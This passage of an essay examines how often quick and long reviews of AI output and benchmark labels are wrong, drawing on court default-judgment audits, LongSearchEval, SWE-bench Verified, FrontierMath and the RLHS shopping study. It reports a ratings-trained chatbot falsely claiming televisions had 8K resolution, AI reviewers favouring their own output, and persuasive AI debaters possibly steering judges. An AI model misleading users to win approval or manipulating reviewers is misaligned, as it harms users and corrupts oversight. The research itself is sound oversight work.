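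Random guessing would give 25%, so the non-experts covered only 9 of the 40 points between guessing and expert performance. Many of them had, or were studying for, a doctorate in another science, and their reviews counted as long by the usual definition. But they lacked the background to recognise which source mattered and to reason from it to an answer.

As with the QuALITY stories, the questions exaggerate the gap between experts and outsiders, because the writers earned bonuses for questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not. A drug's usual dose is easier to look up than the answer to a calculation in quantum mechanics. The experts also scored low enough that a reference standard built from one expert's answer to each of these questions would contain many errors. Still, the experiment shows that a browser and half an hour aren't enough to make a general rater a reliable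 reviewer of advanced chemistry.

### A 55-page file in ten minutes

Courts face a version of the same problem when a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds. The company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contest, but court staff must first check its paperwork. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff have the whole file, about 55 pages on average, and spend about four minutes on it, in which they have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

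*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three trained law students reviewed each case using detailed guidelines, taking 14.1 minutes on average, and the researchers used the majority verdict on each requirement as the gold label. By that standard, 4% of the cases had defects that should have blocked the judgment, for example because the company had sued too late. Inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount owed appeared in 10%, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before getting a judgment.

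These percentages describe only approved cases, so they are not false approval rates. Measuring a false approval rate requires a sample of requests chosen without regard to their outcome. Worledge and colleagues used such a sample, of roughly 90 requests. Six had a defect that should have blocked the judgment, and the court rejected none of the requests on the grounds covered by the audit. The false approval rate was therefore 100%, though it is based on only six cases.

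The researchers also ran an experiment with 66 other law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with the full file and a ten-minute limit per case. Half of the reviews came from students who had only the file, and half from students who also had an AI system's recommendations, with links to the passages it relied on. The table shows both kinds of mistake, based on 204 reviews in each group.

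| Type of defect (defective cases among the 204) | False approvals, no AI | False approvals, with AI | Sound cases rejected, no AI | Sound cases rejected, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment (11) | 27% | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount (18) | 39% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Needs a correction (44) | 14% | 11% | 31% | 18% |

Even without AI, the students caught about 8 of the 11 blocking defects, whereas court staff had caught none of six. The ten-minute limit doesn't readily explain the difference, because the students didn't use all of it. Those without AI spent about 49 seconds on each of seven groups of requirements, or just under six minutes per case, which is less than two minutes more than the staff spent. The students also had an explicit checklist, fresh training and no queue of other cases, and they were much more willing to reject cases. For every defective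 case they stopped on blocking grounds, they wrongly stopped about four sound ones.

The headline result is that AI made students 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The first figure is a relative increase, from about 88.4% to 93.7% of requirements judged correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because defects are rare. Across all the reviews there were 89 defects among $204 \times 7 = 1{,}428$ verdicts. Someone who approved everything without opening a file would score

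$$1 - \frac{89}{1428} = 93.8\%$$

That is slightly better than the students who had AI and much better than those who didn't, but such a reviewer would be useless. The fall in false approvals is better evidence for the AI system, especially for inflated claims, where students missed 1 of 18 with AI and 7 without it. With numbers this small, the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

The AI helped most on requirements that involve searching many pages for a specific fact, which supports the idea from CAMELYON16 that reviewers often fail to look in the right place. Errors fell by 47% to 62% on three such requirements: the date of the last payment, the balance of the debt and the debtor's address. A link to the right page works like the snippets that helped hurried judges in the debate experiments. Overall errors fell by only 5% on the requirement that amounts in two documents match, which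 involves little searching, although students did catch more of the real defects.

A link is only useful if the reviewer reads the page behind it. Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the AI system's mistakes but accepted some that students working without the system had avoided. The experiment lasted four hours, including training, but staff who see a thousand correct recommendations in a row may stop opening the links.

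### AI systems as the long reviewer

Since AI can find the right page, a company might let it do the whole review. The court system, for example, matched the gold labels on about 93% of requirements on its own. Students matched them on 88% without the system and 94% with it, so people added about one percentage point to the AI's accuracy.

*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested an AI reviewer that opens sources, a step ordinary raters often skip. Sixteen models answered 100 questions that required long web searches, such as finding several items that met a list of conditions. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then opened the web pages each answer cited. It marked each part of the answer correct if those pages supported everything the question required, incorrect if they didn't, and unverifiable if the pages would not load. The full evaluation, which included a separate analysis of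 how the models had searched, took about 12 minutes of computing time per answer.

A human reviewer then opened the original pages for 946 parts of 200 answers, without seeing the AI's verdicts. The human and the AI gave the same verdict on 894 parts (94.5%). A second person checked 172 of these parts and agreed with the first person on 160 (93.0%). So the AI disagreed with the first person about as often as the second person did. Cohen's kappa with the first person was 0.90 for the AI and 0.86 for the second person, so chance explains little of the agreement.

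That is strong evidence for a narrow task. Both the AI and the humans checked whether the cited pages supported the answer, and a page can support a false answer. Liu and colleagues also didn't have quick raters judge the same answers without opening the pages, so we don't know how many more errors reviewers caught by opening them. Adding that comparison would be useful and take little work, since they already have the reference verdicts.

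The AI reviewers were less convincing when the question was vaguer. Liu and colleagues also had models go through each search step by step and flag steps that contained something wrong. The models raised 349 flags in a sample that people audited, but among the steps they reviewed, the auditors found none where the searching model had committed to an error. The flags and the audit used different definitions, and a flagged step could still help someone trace a mistake in the final answer. But it would be badly misleading to report the flags as 349 errors.

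Judging which of two programs is better leaves even more room for interpretation. With execution results, the best AI judge in BigCodeArena matched 66.2% of the human votes, while the two experts matched 80.4% and 86.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI judges because they date from 2025 or earlier and saw logs and a first screenshot but couldn't click on anything. A current agent that could use the programs as a person does would probably agree with the voters more often, including on questions of taste.

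An AI reviewer may also be biased towards its own output. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. High agreement in LongSearchEval doesn't contradict this, because a reviewer who only has to check a price or a date on a cited page has little opportunity to favour a familiar style. This bias would matter most when a company uses AI to choose between whole reports or to decide whether a model outperforms its staff.

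Like any consistent rating error, this preference would pass into models trained with RLHF, and the same reviewer would later score the change as an improvement. Before a company lets AI replace its long reviews, it should therefore include human work of known quality among the test items, hide who wrote what, and count how often the AI picks the worse piece because a model wrote it.

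## How often is the long review itself wrong?

Most of the error rates so far depend on the long review being right. Michael and colleagues have the best direct evidence on how often it is. Their debaters had read the stories closely, and half had to argue against the gold label.

### Doubts about unanimous answers

The debates used only questions on which every untimed QuALITY reader had chosen the gold label. Of these questions, 59% had three readers each and the rest had five. After each debate, the debaters rated the label from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct), where 3 meant totally ambiguous or arguable. They gave a 3 in 10% of ratings, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%.

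Michael and colleagues turned these ratings into a ceiling for their judges. They assumed that a judge who always found the truth would match an arguable label half the time. If such a judge never matched a label rated 1 or 2, the ceiling would be

$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.10) - 0.01 - 0.02 = 92\%$$

The paper gives "about 92.5%". The small difference may come from rounding, or from partial credit for the labels rated 2.

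The real ceiling on judges' scores may be higher than 92.5%, because people can often guess which answer a question's writer marked as correct even when they think it is wrong. The researchers had told judges to look for that answer. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, which would happen about 6% of the time if the ceiling were 92.5%. This is weak evidence, though, because they were the best two of a larger group.

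A judge who works out that the writer misread the story gets the point even though the label is wrong. So the debaters' ratings are a better guide than the ceiling to the accuracy of the long review itself. The debaters rated about 3% of the labels as probably wrong and another 10% as having no clear answer.

That is more than bad luck would produce. Suppose each untimed reader was wrong on 15% of these questions, independently of the others, and that readers who were wrong all chose the same wrong option. Among questions on which three readers agreed, the share with a wrong label would be

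$$\frac{0.15^3}{0.85^3 + 0.15^3} \approx 0.5\%$$

With five readers, it would be close to zero. The debaters found several times as many, so the readers probably misread some passages in the same way, and adding more similar readers would not have helped much.

The debaters could be wrong too. Seeing the gold label before rating it may have made them more willing to accept it, while those who had just spent several rounds attacking an answer may have found it more open to dispute than it was. The questions were also unusual, because most of QuALITY's quick readers had been marked wrong on each one. A wrong label makes that more likely, since a quick reader who finds the true answer is marked wrong.

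The debates that judges got wrong give a second estimate. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of them (about three) to a question with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong label. Three out of 154 debates is 2%, close to the share of labels rated 1 or 2. They also tagged 8% of the wrong debates as depending on slight differences in meaning, and 4% as needing large guesses beyond the text. In those debates, the judge may have given a reasonable answer that the reference standard counted as a mistake.

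### Five minutes per question on a very hard exam

Labels can be much less reliable when a question needs specialist knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built to test AI models. Each question's writer supplied an answer and a rationale, and expert reviewers then assessed the question. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they did not expect reviewers to verify a rationale if this would take more than five minutes. A check that short is a quick rating, even when an expert does it, so the labels for harder questions depended mainly on the question's writer being right.

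In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used AI analysis and human review to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading based on the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

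The exam's makers got a lower figure. They had experts audit samples of the questions. When an expert objected, the question's author could reply, and the two sides discussed it until they agreed. Experts ended up disagreeing with 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert had been enough to fail a question, the 18% would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure.

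The estimate depends heavily on how the auditors handle disagreement. If the consensus was right, 7 of every 25 questions that at least one expert rejected had nothing seriously wrong with them. But the question writers took part in reaching that consensus, and although they know their questions best, they also have the strongest reason to defend them. Conflict with the literature is an imperfect test too, since a published paper can be wrong or out of date. For these subjects the true error rate is probably between 18% and 29%, which is far too high for a reference standard that people use to compare models a few points apart.

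The makers have since released HLE-Diamond (2026), which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as the result of cleaning and refining the original questions with input from research communities. A sound question can be dropped because it adds little to a test, so cutting the exam by more than half doesn't mean that more than half of it was wrong. Estimating how many errors remain would require a separate audit of a random sample from the new version.

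### Six engineers overrule three

The original review of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems, was more thorough. Software engineers examined 1,699 problems, three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

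They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the solution to be written in one particular way. For instance, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

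The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. A problem with an unfair test is hard for any model, so it was very likely to end up in this group. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty, or 16.4%.

### Why checking only the failures exaggerates the error rate

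Suppose that a share $e$ of a test's gold labels are wrong, and that a model gives the right answer to a share $s$ of the sound questions. If it never happens to match a wrong label, then among the questions it appears to fail, the share with wrong labels is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

The table uses an invented test in which 5% of the labels are wrong.

| Sound questions the model solves | Wrong labels among the questions it appears to fail |
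|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |

Every row uses the same test. As models improve, they fail fewer of the correctly labeled questions, so wrong labels account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Auditing the failures is therefore an efficient way to find wrong labels, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are in the whole test.

A December 2026 preprint found an extreme case of this in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and examined 69 disputed ones. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the gold labels were wrong and that the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. The wrong labels make up 91% of the disputed questions but only 1.2% of all those tested.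 The 1.2% is a minimum because the researchers could not detect wrong labels that the models agreed with.

*Humanity's Last Exam* used a similar filter from the start, accepting questions only after leading models had failed them. If a question's writer submitted a wrong answer and the models gave the right one, the models were marked wrong and the question passed the filter. This and the five-minute reviews probably account for some of the high error rate.

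The 16.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified is also probably too low. Models can pass an unfair test if they saw the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter that the tests required, along with the software version that introduced it. Consistent success by o3 therefore doesn't prove that the tests for the other 362 problems are fair. Tests can also be too lenient, as METR's maintainers found when they reviewed patches that had passed, and looking at problems that a model fails is a poor way to find such tests.

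METR's maintainers found hardly any valid patches among those that had failed the tests. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged whether it had rejected one.

### A random check that missed most of the errors

Choosing items at random avoids this exaggeration, but it doesn't help if the second review is no better than the first. The clearest example is FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and others checked for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, organised second reviews of a random subsample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but assumed a rate of 10% to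 be conservative.

Both figures were far too low. A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. A thorough human review was to follow. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says it addressed errors in 42% of problems.

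If 42% of the problems in the subsample had errors and the second reviewers found them in 5%, they caught only about one error in eight. This is a rough estimate, because the collection changed over time and some of the errors may have been minor. Counting only the third of problems with fatal errors gives about one in seven.

The likely reason is the amount of work involved. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Reviewers who don't solve the problem themselves have to follow the author's solution and may miss an error in it. An AI system can attempt every problem from scratch many times, and repeated answers that differ from the label can help reviewers find the problems to recheck.

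### What misleads a careful reviewer

Some of these errors come from ambiguous questions. Reviewers can spend a day on a question with two reasonable readings and still disagree, or agree only because they happened to read it the same way. Michael and colleagues point out that in their experiment the "true" answer to an ambiguous question was in effect whatever its writer had meant. In ordinary use, a chatbot would have to resolve the ambiguity using information about the person asking, which a reviewer who sees only the text usually lacks.

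Tiredness is another cause, and may explain why one of the advertising reviewers marked fewer and fewer scenes as faulty. Researchers could measure this by giving each reviewer the items in a different order and checking whether reviewers approve the same item more often when it appears late in a session.

More time doesn't give reviewers expertise they lack, either. Phan and colleagues mention missing expertise as one reason auditors of *Humanity's Last Exam* raised mistaken objections. A chemist may reject a correct answer about an unfamiliar technique or accept a wrong one that sounds standard. A second chemist with the same training will tend to make the same mistake, so choosing reviewers with different backgrounds is often more useful than adding reviewers with similar ones.

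A good argument for a wrong answer can also fool someone who isn't in a hurry. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no deadline, yet in 29% of the debates they got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. Those judges couldn't read the story being debated, but Recchia and colleagues found that people who can look things up are also vulnerable. Reviewers of exam questions face the same risk when they are given a written rationale, because they first see the problem the way its author does.

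Reviewers can also report faults that aren't there. A reviewer given an hour to find a problem may feel that reporting nothing would look lazy, and almost any long answer contains something a determined critic can object to. This may partly explain why METR's maintainers rejected some human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted.

Adding reviewers makes false alarms more common if one objection is enough to fail an item. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a share $f$ of sound items, independently of the others, then with $n$ reviewers the share of sound items that get at least one objection is

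$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If each of six reviewers independently objects to a sound item with probability $f = 5\%$, the chance that at least one objects is 26%. Suppose 10 of 100 items have real faults and the six reviewers find all of them. They will also object to about 24 of the 90 sound items, so most of their objections will be wrong. If a second team then checks the objections and confirms 90% of the real faults and 10% of the false ones, 9 real faults and about 2 false ones remain. OpenAI's extra team did this checking in the SWE-bench audit, and without it the 59.4% figure would be much harder to believe.

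### Who reviews the reviewers?

The six engineers on each SWE-bench problem may have been wrong. OpenAI could have hired nine more to check their work, but then someone could review those nine. If a verdict can be trusted only after someone has reviewed it, every review needs another review, and no verdict can ever be trusted. A larger panel doesn't solve this problem, because its members can all miss the same error. At some point, the verdict has to be settled by something other than another review.

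A physical test can settle a question that reviewers find difficult, as a chemical stain did for the difficult slides in CAMELYON16. A laboratory can likewise measure a melting point that two chemists disagree about. Running a program reliably shows whether it passes its tests, but a person decided what to test. SWE-bench Verified had so many faults because those decisions were often unfair.

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can replace most of the reviewer's work. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks that each step follows from the rules. Fatigue and elegant writing don't affect the check. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the released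 proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for research mathematics.

Even when a computer has checked a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, because the software confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If somebody leaves out the condition that a number must be greater than zero, the formal version may be easy to prove and of no interest. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Still, comparing a statement of a few lines with a published conjecture is much easier than checking a long proof.

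Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a benchmark on this principle. Bloom chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model gets credit only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. Because the problems were open, the benchmark has no recorded answers that could be wrong, as they could in the original FrontierMath, where this was the main weakness, but someone still has to check that the 68 formal statements are correct.

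No objective test, such as a lab stain or a proof assistant, can show whether a summary is faithful to the spirit of a novel or whether a patch is clear enough to maintain. For output like this, the best available rule is to stop when new reviewers who haven't seen the earlier verdicts no longer reach different ones. QuALITY came close to meeting this standard, because fresh readers mostly agreed with its labels. But the debaters later doubted some labels on which all the readers had agreed, so the new reviewers should also differ from the old ones in training or method.

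A low rate of change can be misleading as well. If a share $e$ of the labels are wrong and each round of review finds and corrects a share $d$ of the remaining errors, then after $k$ rounds the share still wrong is

$$e(1-d)^k$$

With FrontierMath's rough figures, $e = 42\%$ and $d = 12\%$, the first round would change 5% of the labels and the fifth would change 3%. After the fifth round, 22% of the labels would still be wrong, though someone who saw only how few labels changed in each round might conclude that the work was nearly finished.

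Planting errors is a simple way to find out how many errors reviewers miss. Researchers take problems whose answers they are sure of, change some of the answers, and mix these problems in with the rest. If reviewers find only 12 of 100 planted errors and also correct 5% of the ordinary labels, the true error rate is probably closer to 42% than 5%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case even this estimate would be too low. The method also can't settle labels that are arguable, like the 10% that the debaters rated in the middle. It is better to record those as unsettled than to keep adding reviewers until one answer wins.

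## When quick and long verdicts differ, is one wrong or are they judging different things?

Another reviewer can settle which label is right only if everyone is answering the same question. A quick rater who approves a lease summary with the wrong notice period has made a mistake by a standard that the rater and a lawyer would share. A rater who prefers a four-line summary to a thorough one may want a different kind of summary than the reviewer does. The verdict change rate counts both disagreements equally, but the error is a good reason to overrule the rater and the preference may not be.

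### Legal reviewers who disagreed

In a lawsuit, one side can require the other to hand over all its documents on some subject. Reviewers sorting the same documents often pick quite different sets, and some specialists concluded that no correct answer exists to score them against. Grossman and Cormack (2012) tested that conclusion in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, using material from a 2009 research exercise.

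Law students and contract lawyers had first marked 49,285 documents as relevant or irrelevant to one of seven mock requests. The teams could appeal any verdict to the senior lawyer who had written guidelines for that request. Teams appealed 2,976 verdicts and won 2,652 times (89%).

Grossman and Cormack then reread just over 600 of the documents on which the senior lawyer had reversed the first verdict. They marked each as clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant, or arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people might disagree. They found the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. Only about 5% were arguable, although Grossman and Cormack had expected most to be.

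The examples make this plausible. One first-pass reviewer accepted a text for a request about the destruction of documents, though it used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech. Another document was arguable because it discussed deleting spare copies of some credit approval lists, and the guidelines didn't make clear whether that counted as destruction.

The appeals may have filtered out many arguable cases, since a team has most reason to appeal when it expects to win. The 324 failed appeals weren't in the sample either. But even if all of those concerned arguable documents, the arguable share of appeals would be only about 15%:

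$$\frac{324 + 0.05 \times 2652}{2976} \approx 15\%$$

Nobody knows how many arguable verdicts the teams let stand. Grossman and Cormack had also both worked on the 2009 exercise, and Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests.

Cormack had reread 100 of the documents on which Grossman had overturned the first verdict. He thought she was clearly wrong about one and that nine were arguable. She judged these ten again without seeing any earlier verdict, and repeated her original decision on five, reversed it on three, and called two arguable. Cormack had found all eight of the documents she now considered clear arguable, including the three on which she reversed herself. So a reviewer's feeling that a case is clear is weak evidence that it is, and the true share of arguable cases may be somewhat above 5%.

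Most of these disagreements were still mistakes, as one would expect when everyone works from the same written guidelines. Raters who choose between two chatbot answers often have much looser instructions, so the 5% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

### When the question changes

Sometimes the instructions set a different question. The debate judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment, for instance, had to find the answer the question's writer had marked as correct, even if they thought the writer had misread the story.

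The question can also change during a review. Michael and colleagues warn that if a user's question is ambiguous, a persuasive AI debater might convince the judge to accept an interpretation that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. A change of standard during a long review can therefore result from manipulation, even if every later step of the reasoning is sound.

The reader's situation also matters. Someone checking a chatbot's cooking instructions at the stove may read them for thirty seconds. A rater who spends the same amount of time will probably judge their clarity and tone more as that person would than a reviewer who studies them for an hour. After an hour, the reviewer has worked out what every confusing sentence means and can no longer easily tell how it would strike a first-time reader.

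First impressions can predict considered ones well. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people watched ten-second clips of 13 college teachers and rated traits such as confidence and optimism. Their ratings correlated above 0.70 with the assessments of students who had spent a whole semester in the teacher's class. Ratings from two-second clips were just as predictive. But the students' assessments were impressions too, so the experiment doesn't show that ten seconds is enough to tell how much a class learned. The cook likewise needs the oven temperature to be correct, and a thirty-second rating gives little assurance of that.

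### Ratings before and after the consequences

A rater may also be judging something that hasn't happened yet. Whether shopping advice was good depends partly on what the customer buys and whether it works. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given before and after people learned how their decisions turned out.

The researchers recruited 200 people online and gave them a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the items' features, so they had to ask a chatbot. They chose whether to buy an item, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. After that, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to keep the item.

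Each participant used one of two chatbots. The researchers had trained one on feedback given straight after a conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, a language model gave the feedback in place of people.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

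The chatbots looked equally good on the first ratings alone. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase had gone. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The theory in the paper helps to separate error from a difference of standard. In simplified form, the two ratings estimate

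$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s;\theta)] \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s;\theta)]$$

Here $U$ is how well things go for the user in situation $s$, and $\theta$ is what the user wants. The user's belief about the situation, $b$, comes partly from the chatbot. The other belief, $P$, doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. Since $\theta$ is the same in both ratings, any difference between them comes from the beliefs. By this account, the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 corrects a mistake.

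That is a fair description of the experiment, because the researchers assigned the requirement and participants had no chance to change what they wanted. It fits less well elsewhere. A tenant who follows good advice to negotiate but meets a stubborn landlord may rate the advice poorly because of bad luck. Simulating many outcomes reduces this problem, because the luck averages out. What people want can also change. Someone who buys a guitar to learn it may have lost interest by the second rating, so both $\theta$ and the belief differ.

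The hindsight ratings would also have missed bad advice when a chatbot talked someone out of a good purchase, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating.

### Why a choice in the moment can mislead

The case for trusting considered verdicts is strongest when people regret their own behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, though the guest would rather have it moved out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

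Their model splits a user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part. Each item on the platform has an average value $v$ to the forward-looking part while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. Each item also takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. With probability $p$, an item appeals to impulse, and the user automatically goes on to the next one. In the basic version, the expected net value of a visit works out as

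$$\frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}$$

The first term covers the $1/(1-q)$ items that the user views, on average, while still interested. The second is the loss from the $p/(1-p)$ further items that the user then views on impulse. Suppose $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$.

| Chance that an item appeals to impulse ($p$) | Items viewed per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
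| 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

As $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the user views nearly three times as much and gains almost nothing from it. At 0.96, a user who can foresee the result stops visiting. Until that point, the platform's figures would have looked steadily better. In other cases, longer visits do mean happier users, for example when better content raises $q$.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking part's preferences are the person's actual ones, so their model is not proof that those preferences should take priority. They cite some support for the assumption from experiments in which people induced to give up social media were no less happy, and in some cases happier. A paid rater comparing two answers also acts more deliberately than someone reaching for another chip, so the warning applies best to clicks, time spent, and votes cast for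 fun.

### Can analysis make a preference worse?

A long review usually involves explaining the verdict as well as gathering more information, and explaining may make the verdict worse. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students tasted strawberry jams and rated how much they liked them. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about an unrelated decision. The correlation between students' ratings and experts' rankings was 0.11 for those who had analysed the jams and 0.55 for those who hadn't.

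The usual explanation is that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. A taster who can describe chunkiness but not flavour may start to rate the jams by chunkiness. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people often form satisfactory preferences without analysis, and that analysis can do harm when a contrary reason happens to come to mind. Experts may be less vulnerable because, according to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons does not distort their feelings in the same way.

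One weakness of the jam experiment is that most students who analysed the jams did so only after tasting all five, so their memories of the flavours may have blurred. According to The MIT Press Reader, five people in an early version gave their reasons after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are far too few to settle the question. The choice of reference standard is a bigger problem, because a student who loves the jam that experts rank last isn't wrong about what she loves. Later satisfaction is a better test of a preference, and Wilson and colleagues also found that people who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with what they had chosen.

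Later research has cast much more doubt on a related claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 399 students, who chose among four cars or apartments under the conditions that supporters of the claim had identified as most favourable. It found no advantage for distraction. Earlier positive results had come from small studies. The finding undermines the broader lesson that many people drew from the jam experiment, that thinking is bad for complex choices, although it doesn't address that experiment's own question, which was about giving reasons.

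Deliberation helps when there is a right answer to calculate. In *Time Is Money*, people chose between financial options, and the researchers scored the choices by expected value. The 48 participants who were encouraged to think in depth averaged 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the 50 who relied on intuition.

Giving reasons can also change the standard people judge by. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, participants who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms when they judged dilemmas. In one experiment, they took no longer to answer than the other participants, so extra time can't explain the shift. Whether the new verdicts are more accurate depends on how much weight norms deserve.

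Companies that use long reviews could reduce this problem by asking reviewers for a verdict before they write their explanation, then asking whether writing it changed their minds. If a reviewer switches verdicts while writing but has found no new facts, the explaining must have caused the change. On a question of taste, that is a poor reason to prefer the later verdict.

### Does a better informed self have the final say?

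Philosophers have long disputed which of a person's preferences count when their current wishes differ from the ones they would have if informed. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for someone is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. This view is appealing when someone wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects, because satisfying that wish would not be good for them.

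Railton's informed self is an adviser and need not recommend what it would choose for itself. An expert programmer may like dense code without comments and still see that a beginner needs comments. Someone who follows Railton when doing a long review would therefore ask what the actual user should want, which is harder to judge than which answer the reviewer likes.

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, mainly because the adviser would have to compare whole lives. To do this fairly, the adviser would need to know from the inside what each life is like, but some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. A person who has already lived in a modern city can't then experience a sheltered religious community as its members do, so no single adviser could have all the relevant knowledge at once.

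Connie Rosati raised a further objection in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she holds that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser transformed by complete knowledge might care about very different things, so it isn't clear why the actual person should listen. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to their own.

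*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* considers five objections and concludes that the informed version of the theory is more plausible than its critics maintain. Much of the difficulty also comes from requiring "full" information. A reviewer who has spent two hours with a lease has not lived another life, and is still the sort of person whose advice a tenant can understand. Sobel's objection hardly applies here. Rosati's still might, if the reviewer is a lawyer who cares about things the tenant doesn't.

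Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that my informed self can reasonably want me to want something only if it could reliably convey to me the information that supports wanting it. This is a serious restriction for a theory of well-being, since much of what an all-knowing adviser knows could never be passed on, but it is a sensible working rule for reviews of AI output. A reviewer who says an answer is worse, but can't give a reason the user could understand and care about, has little claim to overrule the user.

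### Three checks on a disagreement

A company can check whether an outside fact settles the item, whether independent reviewers doing long reviews agree, and whether the quick rater accepts the correction after seeing the reason for it. Only the outside fact is sometimes decisive on its own.

In an invented case, a lease summary says that the tenant must give one month's notice, and a quick rater approves it. The lease says two months, so the summary is wrong unless a later amendment changed the notice period. Three lawyers working separately all reject the summary. When the rater sees the clause, she agrees at once that she was wrong. All three checks point to an error, so the quick rating should count as one.

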